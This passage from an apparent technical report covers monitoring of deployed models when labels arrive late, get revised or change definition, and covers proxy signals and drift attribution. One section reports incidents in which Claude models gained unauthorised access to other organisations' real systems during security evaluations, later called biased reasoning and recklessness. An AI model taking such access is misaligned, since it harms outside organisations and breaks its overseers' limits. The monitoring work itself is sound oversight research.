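The simplest remedy is to build the baseline from past labels as they stood at the same age as the ones the monitor will use. In the example with provisional negatives, the operators would count the past cases that investigators had confirmed within 14 days of the task, which average 0.63 a day. The daily score becomes x ln 3 − 1.26 and averages +0.82 after the rate triples. The alarm then comes about 7 days after the 14-day window ends, or 21 days after the shift. The detector from the previous section, which uses each confirmation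 as it arrives, needs about 13 days but has to recalculate past scores.

Like the correction for varying lags, this remedy fails if the lags change. Song and Minku found that defects introduced later in a project's life generally took longer to find. They suggest that developers may examine early code more closely, or that fixing defects takes longer as the code grows. Slower discovery may partly explain why the recorded share of faulty changes in the Camel project fell from about 40% to less than 10%. Cabral and colleagues, who reported the fall, could not tell whether the software had matured or defects had been quicker to find at first.

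For overturned cases, operators can instead model the errors in the first labels. Suppose investigators wrongly confirm 0.25 harmless tasks a day, and this number does not depend on the assistant's behaviour. A tripling of the real harm then raises first confirmations from 1.25 to 3.25 a day. The score for a day with x first confirmations becomes

x ln(3.25 / 1.25) − 2,

and averages +1.11 after the shift. With the threshold at 5.90, the guarantee of at least a year between false alarms is restored and the delay is 5.3 days instead of 4.6, not counting the time until the first verdict. Accepting some wrong confirmations thus costs less than a day, while waiting for final verdicts would add the whole time that an appeal or second review takes.

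However, if new investigators wrongly confirm 0.5 tasks a day, the stream rises to 1.5 a day even though the assistant hasn't changed. The operators therefore need to keep checking how many first verdicts are later overturned.

### Keeping what was known at the time

Neither remedy works if the database overwrites old verdicts. Operators need dated snapshots, or a record for each task that keeps every verdict and its date. Song and Minku give each label two times, the time u of the case and the time T at which someone looks up the label. A task from March 1 might be labelled harmless as of March 15, because the window has closed, harmful as of April 2, after a complaint, and harmless again as of April 20, after an appeal.

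To test a monitor on past data, the operators replay the record one day at a time and give the monitor only the labels that existed on that day. If they used today's labels, the detector tuned to one false alarm a year would appear to meet its target in the test but then raise about four a year in use. Economists likewise keep dated copies of official statistics, because agencies revise them.

Studies of defect prediction have often evaluated models as if the true labels were known at once. Song and Minku note that earlier work did this even when it trained its models on delayed labels. Cabral and colleagues cite a finding by Tan and colleagues that ignoring the delay makes predictors look better than they are.

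### Why edited labels can break a guarantee

The guarantee of an e-process requires that the gambler place each bet before knowing the result, and that the result then stand. Suppose the operators instead recalculate the gambler's fortune every evening from the labels currently in the database. When investigators overturn three confirmations, the fortune drops as if the gambler had never won those bets. When a batch of old complaints arrives, it jumps. Each evening's figure is calculated from a different record of past results, so the guarantee need not hold for the sequence of figures.

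Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm when following a single fortune over time, not when following the highest of several. With the alarm at £20, the limit is 5% for one version of the record, but rises to 10% for two versions and 50% for ten, even if each version is fair on its own. If the record changes every night, the limit soon becomes too high to be useful.

The way people edit labels can do more damage. If the evidence is already close to the alarm threshold, the team may search recent tasks more thoroughly and find two more harmful ones. Those cases are real, but the odds of the bet were set for an ordinary search. A thorough search will often find extra cases even when the assistant has not changed, so coming close to the threshold can itself lead to a false alarm.

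The detector for varying lags also recalculates past days, but it only adds confirmations, at a rate the operators specified in advance. To handle other revisions safely, the operators can leave settled bets unchanged and treat each revision as a new, dated event. They could run one monitor on first labels and another on final labels, each with its own baseline. The first monitor is faster, and the second catches what the first labels got wrong. If each averages at most one false alarm a year, the pair averages at most about two.

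### When the definition changes

Changing the definition of a label can have a far larger effect than ordinary corrections. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied three automatic methods to the history of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to find the code changes that fixed security vulnerabilities. Two of the methods used the same input but agreed on only 16 changes, while 113 were unique to one method and 145 to the other. The third method searched developers' messages for words associated with vulnerabilities and found 1,086 changes, 951 of which neither of the others found.

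A team that switched to the third method would record several times as many vulnerability fixes from the same code and history. Tran and colleagues also found that no method was best for every purpose, so a team may have a good reason to switch.

After the definition of a harmful task changes, operators can apply the old and new definitions to the same past tasks. If the old definition finds 40 harmful tasks and the new one finds 60, they can multiply the old baseline by 1.5. If the old definition finds about one harmful task a day, finding 40 takes about 40 days of tasks, and the ratio will still be uncertain. Operators should also store the definition with each label, since a judge whose standards change can alter the definition without anyone deciding to change it.

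### Anthropic's revised count of incidents

In 2026 Anthropic revised a count and a classification of incidents within six weeks. The incidents occurred during security evaluations of its Claude models, not during customers' use, and in each one a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. The company started its review on July 23, found three incidents the next day, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. It published a second report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on September 9.

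| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Incidents found | 3, in 6 runs | 4, in 7 runs |
| Earliest incident | April | January |
| Classification | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness |

The fourth incident dates from January 2026. The July search missed the set of transcripts that contained it, and Anthropic identified that set only in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The January run was therefore in effect a provisional negative for about seven months. Finding the incident also moved the date of the earliest known incident back by three months, which would matter when dating the start of a shift.

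Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives about 1 in 47,000 for July and 1 in 120 million for September, but the rate fell only because the second set of transcripts was larger and more varied.

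The classification of the first three incidents changed even though the facts did not. Anthropic wrote in September that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed, and that its wish to publish quickly had limited the first analysis. A count of unauthorised access would have risen from three to four, while a count of alignment failures could have risen from none to at least three without any new event. Operators who need a stable series should therefore count what a model did and record the explanation separately.

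The September labels were provisional too. Anthropic had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth as the others, and METR was to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

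## Signals that arrive before the labels

The assistant's operators wait 14 days for the first confirmation, but they already have every request, every action the assistant took and every classifier flag. The table lists five common kinds of proxy signal that use such data.

| Signal | What goes in | What the monitor computes | What it assumes | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output tests | Recent inputs or outputs and an older sample | How far the two samples differ | A harmful change also alters the inputs or outputs | A new relation between inputs and correct outputs |
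| Confidence-based estimates | The model's stated probabilities | The error rate that those probabilities imply | The probabilities still match outcomes | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Error prediction | Recent inputs and older labelled cases | How often a second model expects an error | The model still fails on the same kinds of case | New errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Disagreement | Recent inputs and several plausible models | How often the models disagree | Plausible models disagree where they are wrong | Errors that all the models share |
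| Fixed prompts | Repeated answers to the same few prompts | Whether the mix of answers has changed | A change that matters also alters these answers | Changes in the users or the world |

### Tests on inputs and outputs

The simplest proxy compares recent inputs, or the model's recent scores, with a sample from a period when the model worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works out, for every value, what share of each sample lies below it, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. The Population Stability Index, which is popular in finance, sorts values into bands and computes

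PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of older values in band i and aᵢ the share of recent ones. If tasks with attachments rose from 10% to 20% of the assistant's work, the index would be 0.08. If they rose to 30%, it would be 0.27. Financial firms commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, although Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

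A different problem with significance tests is that they react to trivial changes when samples are large. If the operators compare two days of 100,000 tasks each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level reacts to a gap of about 0.6 percentage points, which the difference between a Friday and a Saturday could easily produce. The tripling of harmful tasks, from 1 to 3 in 100,000, is a change of 0.002 points, which is far too small for the test to detect. The test can help detect a rare behaviour only if some broader change accompanies that behaviour.

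### Why some shifts leave no trace in the proxies

In an experiment published in April 2026, Solozobov used a public dataset of 590,540 online card payments over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple fraud model was trained on the first 30 days and monitored over five further 30-day windows. The monitor tracked the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features, and combined them with the age and completeness of the labels into one evidence-quality score. Solozobov altered the data in three ways and counted a detection whenever this score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the unaltered data.

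| Change to the data | Windows in which the proxies detected it |
|---|---|
| Growing noise in three input features | 5 of 5 |
| Growing noise in the features, and wrong labels on 3% to 30% of payments | 5 of 5 |
| A growing share of frauds relabelled as genuine, with the inputs left alone | 0 of 5 |

In the last scenario, the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. By the fifth window, a version of the score that used the labels had dropped to 0.008, while the proxy version was 0.294, the same as it would have been without any change.

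This failure follows from the data available to the monitor. Let f be the deployed model and let Z = g(X, f(X)) be any quantity that a monitor computes from inputs and outputs. If the model is fixed and the inputs have the same distribution as before, Z also has the same distribution as before, whatever has happened to the correct answers. Any alarm based on Z then satisfies

P(alarm | shift) = P(alarm | no shift).

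If the operators limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, their chance of detecting this kind of shift is also 5%. A better statistic, a larger monitoring model or ten times as much data would not help, because none of them adds information about outcomes.

Solozobov's design guaranteed the zero, because only the labels changed and the proxies received exactly the same numbers twice. The experiment illustrates the limit but gives no evidence of how often real fraudsters manage to leave the inputs unchanged. Its successes are less impressive than they look, because a real operator has no unaltered copy of the same payments for comparison. In the first window, the added noise pushed the feature proxy from 0.95 to zero, on a scale where 1 is healthy. The model's F1 score was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it, so the proxy had detected a harmless change.

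To detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, a monitor needs data that depend on the outcomes, such as customer complaints, decisions that staff overrule, or the first few labels to arrive. Solozobov lists all of these as proxies, and also rates disagreement between models as moderately able to detect such a change, which seems too generous. A fixed model's output depends only on its inputs, so disagreement between two models can reveal the change only if one of them has learned from newer labels.

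The limit is less severe for an AI agent. If the supplier replaces the assistant's model, the outputs can change even when the inputs don't, and the harmful act is itself an output. A classifier can detect that the assistant sent a file to an outside service long before an investigator confirms that this was wrong. It would still miss a change in facts outside the record, for instance if users stopped approving transfers they used to approve by telephone.

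### Error rates estimated from the model's confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each verdict. Confidence-based performance estimation counts every case in fractions, as Prati and de Faria do for pending ones, and uses no recent labels at all. It needs probabilities that are calibrated, meaning that they match actual outcomes. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas used in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. If p is a case's calibrated probability of fraud, then

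true positives = Σ p and false positives = Σ (1 − p), over the flagged cases,

false negatives = Σ p and true negatives = Σ (1 − p), over the other cases.

Suppose a model flags ten payments that it gives a 70% probability of fraud and lets through 1,000 that it gives a 1% probability. The expected counts are 7 frauds caught, 3 false flags and 10 frauds missed. Estimated precision is therefore 70%, and estimated recall is 7 out of 17, or 41%.

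*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which concerns classifiers used as safety filters, proves that if a score of S always means the verdict is correct with probability S, the average score equals the share of correct verdicts. It proves this separately for each verdict. The condition must hold for current traffic, but a calibration fitted to one period's labels may not hold in the next.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the model's probabilities are no longer calibrated. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, so that 3% of the payments let through are now fraudulent. The model misses 30 frauds instead of 10, and its recall falls to 7 out of 37, or 19%. If the payments look the same as before, the model gives them the same probabilities, and the estimated recall, which is computed from those probabilities, stays at 41%.

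Calibration can be poor for the rare class even when it looks perfect overall. Suppose a fraud model is 99% confident in each of 1,000 verdicts. It lets through 990 payments, of which 985 are genuine, and flags 10, of which 5 are fraud. The confidence scores give the correct overall accuracy, 99%, but they also imply 99% precision for the flags, and the true figure is 50%. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the confidence separately for each class. They report better estimates under a range of shifts in the data, but the adjustment cannot account for a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

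Estimates made without labels can also become less accurate over time. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) follows gradual changes by linking each current case to earlier labelled ones, and shows that the estimate's error may grow in proportion to time. If the linked cases have contradictory labels, the method treats its estimate as uncertain. Once the uncertainty passes a threshold, the method requests labels for the cases that contribute most to it. However, a sudden change that leaves the inputs looking familiar would not raise the uncertainty.

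### Old labels applied to new inputs

Another way to estimate current performance is to adjust older labelled cases to resemble recent ones. *Importance weighting* counts an old case more heavily if inputs like it have become more common. It assumes that a given input still leads to the same outcomes. *Optimal transport* pairs recent cases with old ones and carries over the old labels. It assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not.

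*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers actually listened less. In another, a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of customers. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

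| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of their behaviour | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held and worse than using no method when it did not. When both changes happened together, the operators' best option was to assume that performance had stayed the same. They could not tell from the recorded inputs alone which assumption was right, because a customer who stopped listening and a customer whose data went missing both show zero activity.

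Leest and colleagues use records from the data pipeline, such as whether each database lookup succeeded, to identify faults. They reproduce the fault on the old labelled cases, then weight those cases using only the inputs the fault did not affect. This generally improved the estimates across their datasets, but the method works only for faults that somebody has thought to record.

### A second model that predicts the errors

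A model often fails on particular groups of cases, and a second model can learn to recognise those groups without being able to do the first model's job. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, turn this into an alarm in three steps:

1. They train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the first model's error.
2. On further labelled cases, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that fewer than 20% of the cases above it have a low true error.
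3. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful changes to it.

The last step relies on the inequality

share of high errors ≥ share selected − share wrongly selected.

The share wrongly selected is unknown without labels, so Amoukou and colleagues assume that it never exceeds its value in the original data. The limit on false alarms holds only under this assumption. In their experiments, the assumption held about half the time, and the excess in the other half was often below one percentage point. An excess of that size is small for a model that makes errors every day, but for the assistant, one percentage point is 1,000 tasks a day, compared with three harmful ones after the shift.

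Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on data about house prices, bicycle hire, home loans and health. They trained models on data that mostly or entirely left out part of the population, then gradually brought that part back, which produced 7,273 shifts. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the size of errors. They still ranked cases well enough for the monitor to catch 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. An alarm based on the average predicted error caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The two catch rates are not strictly comparable, because each method had its own definition of a harmful shift.

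The method performed worse on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to data up to 2018. The method caught 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false. The alarm based on average predicted error caught 1% of harmful shifts.

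*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Mastercard, called PRODEM. Its second model can be larger than the fraud model it monitors because it doesn't have to approve payments in real time. It is trained both to reproduce the fraud model's scores and to predict its errors. PRODEM raises an alarm if the estimated share of fraud caught, by value, falls below 75% of its baseline. It also raises one if false positives, or their ratio to true positives, rise by more than 25%.

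The test used nine months of card transaction data and nine months of card account data. The fraud model learned from the first two months and the second model from the third, which left six months for testing. On the transaction data, 66% of the errors PRODEM predicted were real, and it predicted 64% of all real errors. On both datasets, it raised its alarm in the fourth test month. The best alternatives, such as tracking the uncertainty in the fraud model's output, raised theirs in the fifth.

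A lead of one month is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Each dataset contained only one decline, and Sethi and colleagues do not report how often PRODEM would raise an alarm when a model had not declined, so its earlier alarm may partly reflect a more sensitive threshold. Sethi and colleagues also put the confirmation lag at one to six months, yet they trained the second model on the third month's labels in time to monitor the fourth. In deployment, it would have to learn from older errors.

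### Disagreement among plausible models

Models that fit the same training data equally well tend to agree on cases like those in the data and to differ on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this disagreement in a monitoring method called D3M. D3M trains one network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible scores for each case, which takes less computation than training many separate networks. The monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions from that distribution. It measures how often each set differs from the model's usual predictions on a batch of cases, and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this on batches of normal data shows how high the rate goes by chance. D3M raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is higher than the rates for, for example, 90% of the normal batches.

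The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts that were known to harm the model, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10% per batch.

| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected version of a photograph test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

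A detection rate of 25% is not far above the 10% that chance would give. The heart disease results had standard deviations of 19 to 33 points between runs, so the drop from 38% to 25% is probably noise. An older method, Detectron, reached 57% with 20 heart disease cases and 82% with 50. However, it needs the original training data to retrain models during monitoring, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep that data on the device that runs the model.

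A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days worked almost as well on later patients, and D3M correctly raised an alarm only rarely. When the training data covered only patients aged 18 to 52 and the test data included other ages, performance dropped, and D3M detected the change.

The proof that disagreement tracks errors assumes that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. The plausible models are also trained on the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same way. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) addresses the second problem by adding an outside general-purpose model. It blends that model's predictions with the deployed model's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how often the deployed model agrees with the blend. This gave better estimates than methods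 that use only the deployed model's outputs.

### Fixed prompts for served language models

A company that uses a language model through a supplier's interface often cannot tell whether the supplier has changed the model. If the company repeatedly sends the same prompts, a lasting change in the answers must come from the system behind the interface. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including further training, a compressed version of the model and a new system prompt (the supplier's standing instruction to the model).

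In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models each write 2,000 fictional reviews. They measured features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare these across models. To limit false alarms, they divided the permitted error rate among the features or combined the results into a single p-value. Simple features were enough to distinguish models, but 2,000 reviews is a lot of text to generate for a regular check.

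*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check relays using only very short answers. Relays are companies that resell access to other firms' models, and they could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Each of the five prompts asks the model to choose from a set of options, such as numbers, letters or colours, because models have characteristic preferences even when told to choose at random. The method uses a chi-squared test to compare 50 answers to each prompt with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. It then combines the five p-values so that one very small value can dominate, since some prompts may not distinguish a given pair of models.

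Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. In most pairs the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001, and in the hardest pair it was about 0.005. For the four models they studied in more detail, over 99.5% of decisions were correct across genuine and substituted models. One test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so running it daily would cost roughly $1 to $18 a year. A user who did this and raised an alarm at p < 1/365 would get about one false alarm a year. These false alarms might cluster, because every day's test uses the same stored answers.

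More detailed outputs reveal smaller changes. Some interfaces return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes as small as one step of further training, and prompts of one token worked almost as well as longer ones. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned log probabilities.

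None of these tests measures harm. A single training step may alter the probabilities without affecting any user, and the number a model picks most often is little guide to whether it will leak private data. The tests also do not identify the cause of a change. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, configuration changes sometimes triggered the alarm even though the model was the same. A dishonest relay could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

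### An early noisy signal against a late exact one

The assistant's operators could count the classifier's flags without waiting for anyone to review them. With the stronger classifier, which wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 100,000, daily flags rise from 1.8 before the shift to 3.4 after it. With the weaker one, which wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, they rise from 10.8 to 12.4.

These changes provide 0.56 units of information a day with the stronger classifier and 0.11 with the weaker one, compared with 1.30 for confirmed cases. At the threshold of 5.90, detection takes about 10.5 days with the stronger classifier and about 52 with the weaker one. It takes 18.6 days with confirmed cases, including the 14-day lag, so only the stronger classifier's flags are faster than the labels.

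In general, with a confirmation lag of L days, a threshold h and information D per day, the proxy raises the alarm first if

h / D_proxy < L + h / D_label,

which is the same as

L > h (1 / D_proxy − 1 / D_label).

The right-hand side is the extra time the proxy needs because of its noise, which is 5.9 days for the stronger classifier and about 48 days for the weaker one. With a lag of a year or more, as in credit, even the weaker classifier would give a much earlier alarm than the labels. With the assistant's lag of 14 days, a classifier that catches 80% of harmful tasks gives an earlier alarm than the labels only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 2.7 harmless tasks in 100,000.

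When the shift raises the number of flags only slightly, from μ₀ to μ₁ a day, the information is close to

D ≈ (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2μ₀).

The delay is then roughly proportional to the number of flags on a normal day. Most of the weaker classifier's flags are false, so halving its false flags would cut its delay almost in half.

The comparison also depends on the size of the shift. The next table uses a separate detector built for each size, each set to one false alarm a year.

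| Rate after the shift | Stronger classifier's flags | Weaker classifier's flags | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cases a day | 38 days | 204 days | 29 days |
| 3 cases a day | 10.5 days | 52 days | 18.6 days |
| 10 cases a day | About 1 day | 3 days | 14.4 days |

Labels reveal a doubling sooner than either classifier's flags do, because the evidence takes so long to build up that precision matters more than a two-week head start. For a tenfold rise, even the weaker classifier's flags raise the alarm more than eleven days before the labels. Unreviewed flags are therefore most useful for large shifts, which also do the most damage per day of delay.

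A stricter threshold narrows the flags' lead over the labels. Moving to one false alarm in ten years adds about 4 days to the stronger classifier's delay and less than 2 days to the labels' delay. The flags would still be faster, at 14.6 days against 20.3.

All these figures assume that the classifier's error rates stay the same. If a new group of users pushed the weaker classifier's false flags from 10 to 11.6 a day, the operators would see the same rise as after a tripling of harm. The limit of one false alarm a year covers chance variation around a stable average, but not a 16% rise in false flags. Confirmed cases arrive later but do not have this weakness. If people can check the flags, their verdicts on a small random sample can correct the classifier's count, as in prediction-powered inference, but those verdicts may also be late.

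### Checking a proxy once the labels arrive

Even when labels arrive too late to raise the first alarm, operators can use them to check whether the proxy is reliable. As with the labels, they need to keep the proxy's value as it stood on each day, along with the versions of the model and the classifier. Once the labels for a day are final, operators can compare them with the proxy's value from that day.

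The operators first compare ordinary error rates. In 100 normal days, the stronger classifier flags about 180 tasks. About 80 of these should be labelled harmful, along with another 20 that the classifier missed. With so few cases, the measured catch rate would be 80%, give or take 8 percentage points, and there would be 1 false flag a day, give or take 0.2. If either figure moves outside its range in a later period, the operators have to recalculate the threshold for unreviewed flags.

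A proxy can pass this check and still fail to respond to a shift. When nothing has changed, daily variation in harmful tasks is mostly chance, so even a perfect match of averages does not show that the proxy would move with a real change. To test that, the operators need to compare periods between which the behaviour did change, as Sethi and colleagues do for PRODEM with the first and sixth test months.

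| Measure | Data | Actual change | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud value caught | Transactions | −56% | −34% |
| Share of fraud value caught | Accounts | −32% | −51% |
| False positives | Transactions | +201% | +170% |
| False positives | Accounts | +173% | +144% |

PRODEM got the direction of change right every time. It underestimated the growth in false positives by about a sixth on both datasets, which an operator could perhaps correct for. Its estimates of fraud value were too optimistic on one dataset and too pessimistic on the other, so no fixed correction would work for both. These estimates would be good enough to justify an alarm, but not to calculate how much money the bank was losing.

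Operators should also check whether each alarm was correct. They can run CUSUM on the final labels, ordered by task date, to see whether the harmful rate had risen by the time of the alarm. The record of correct and false alarms builds up slowly, and if labels confirmed seven of a proxy's first ten alarms, the true share of correct alarms could still be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

If operators withdraw the model after an alarm, the harm stops, and later labels may make a correct alarm look false. They should therefore judge the alarm by tasks done before the withdrawal. In the 10.5 days that the stronger classifier's flags take to reveal a tripling in the harm rate, the assistant would carry out about 31 harmful tasks, compared with about 10 at the base rate. Two weeks later, the labels for those days would clearly show whether the rate had tripled.

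## Telling a change in the model from a change in its users or its judge

Once labels confirm that the rate of harmful tasks has tripled, the assistant's operators still have to find out why. The supplier may have changed the model, or users may be bringing riskier tasks. If the alarm came from a judge's scores, the judge may have changed. Misattribution, or blaming the wrong cause, leads to the wrong repair. As Leest and colleagues point out, the same shift in the data may require retraining if the population has changed, or fixing a database table if the data are faulty.

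Hospitals faced this problem at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted how many patients a model flagged as possibly having sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Between three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, which alone would have raised the share to 14%, but the number of flags also rose by 43%. Monitoring this share would have raised an alarm without showing whether the model had become worse or the patients sicker.

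### When the base rate changes

A change in the base rate is easy to mistake for a fault in the model. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) gives the example of a dengue outbreak. More patients have dengue, so P(y) changes, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before, so P(X | y) stays the same. Statisticians call this *label shift*.

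Now suppose the outbreak ends. The table follows a hypothetical model that always catches 95% of dengue cases (its recall) and clears 80% of other patients (its specificity).

| Patients with dengue | Cases caught, per 1,000 patients | False flags, per 1,000 patients | Precision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 380 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 76% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 35% | 18.5% |
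| 2% | 19 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 9% | 19.7% |

Precision falls with the base rate, as it does for the assistant's flags. The error rate depends on the base rate π as well:

error rate = π (1 − recall) + (1 − π)(1 − specificity).

This model is wrong about 5% of patients with dengue and 20% of the others, so its error rate rises as dengue becomes rarer. If the base rate fell from 40% to 10% at a clinic with 100 patients a day, a CUSUM built to detect the resulting rise in errors, and set to one false alarm a year, would raise an alarm after about eight days. Errors would be more common because the outbreak had ended. The model might need a new decision threshold, but it would recognise dengue as well as before. If a model is wrong more often about positive cases, its error rate rises as those cases become more common.

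Recall and specificity stay the same under label shift, which is why Prati and de Faria monitor them instead of the error rate. Both measures can still change if the patients within one class change, for instance if a new strain of dengue causes milder symptoms.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how the base rate affects precision, using real data. Their detector looked for economic announcements by marking unusually large two-minute moves in the price of stock-index futures. They ran it on three sets of dates and used official records to check which dates had an announcement. In the first set every date had one, so precision was bound to be 100%. In the second, 82% of dates had one and precision was 91%. In the third, only 10.5% did and precision was 18%, whereas the average of the first two results would have suggested about 95%. Huang and colleagues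 calculate that the detector wrongly marks about 36% of dates without an announcement, a rate that could not be measured on the first set because it had no such dates.

Operators can look for a change in the base rate before labels arrive. Evans and G'Sell run CUSUM on the model's own scores. If the base rate moves from π₀ to π₁ and the model gives a patient a probability s of having dengue, that patient's likelihood ratio is

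(π₁ / π₀) s + [(1 − π₁) / (1 − π₀)] (1 − s).

When the detector tests for a fall in the base rate from 40% to 10%, a patient with a 10% score multiplies the evidence for the fall by 1.375, and one with a 90% score multiplies it by 0.375. If this detector and the error monitor raise alarms at about the same time, a change in the base rate is a plausible explanation. But the formula assumes that the model and the symptoms have not changed, and a new model version that gave everyone lower scores would also trigger the detector's alarm.

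The base rate may also explain only part of a decline. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a detector of internal ocean waves in satellite images. Test results adjusted to the expected base rate gave 93% precision and 83% recall, but in use the detector achieved 79% and 67%. The chance that it scored a random true case above a random false one also fell, from 0.993 to 0.933. That measure does not depend on the base rate, so the live images must have been harder for the detector than the test images.

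Some procedures therefore rule out simpler causes first. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests whether a decline in a credit model's performance comes from a different mix of borrowers, then whether it comes from a change in the inputs, and attributes only the remainder to the model. Dolin and colleagues test for label shift before concept drift. They also suggest checking whether the inputs have changed within each outcome class, which does not happen under label shift. But what remains after elimination includes every cause that nobody tested for, such as a data fault or a new labelling rule.

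### A monitor with two axes

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, a paper from September 2026, measures a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes separately. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It mixes labelled cases from an older reference period with an equal number of recent ones.
2. One classifier guesses from the inputs alone whether each case is old or recent.
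3. A second classifier makes the same guess from the inputs and the outcome together.
4. The monitor scores both on cases they were not trained on, using the average log loss, which is 0 for perfect guesses and ln 2, or 0.693, for coin tosses.

If L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the first and second classifier, then

change in the inputs = ln 2 − L₁,

change in the relation = L₁ − L₂.

Suppose fraudsters change tactics but keep their payments looking ordinary. The first classifier does no better than chance. The second does better, because a payment of a certain kind that turned out to be fraud is more likely to be recent. A companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026), proves that the true value of the second measure is zero whenever the relation is unchanged, however much the inputs have changed.

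The monitor can give three results. If the relation has changed, the operators should retrain the model. If only the inputs have changed, they can keep it. If the old and recent inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that it cannot compare them, and the operators need more data. The third result is needed because the measures of change in the inputs and in the relation cannot add up to more than ln 2, so when the inputs change very greatly, the measure for the relation is close to zero even if the relation has changed too.

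A change in the base rate is hard to classify under this scheme. When a dengue outbreak ends, a patient with given symptoms is less likely to have dengue, so P(y | X) has changed even though the disease has not. The monitor would probably recommend retraining, although a new threshold might be enough. Oda's benchmark did not include such a stream.

### Results at matched false-alarm settings

The benchmark used four kinds of artificial stream, with 20,000 cases per stream and ten runs of each kind. In two kinds, SEA and STAGGER, the relation between inputs and labels changed halfway through. In the third, only the inputs changed, and in the fourth, nothing changed. Because detectors have different default sensitivities, Oda also tuned the older ones on separate unchanged streams to look for settings that gave no false alarms.

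| Detector | Result with no false alarms on unchanged streams |
|---|---|
| DDM and EDDM | No setting achieved this |
| Page–Hinkley | Missed every SEA change |
| ADWIN | Missed 60% of SEA changes |
| D3, which sees only inputs | Missed every change in the relation |
| Two-axis monitor | Missed no changes and named every cause correctly |

ADWIN was the best detector in Farran's experiment, so these rankings depend heavily on the kind of change. The two-axis monitor raised no false alarms, but it was tested in only 40 runs, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

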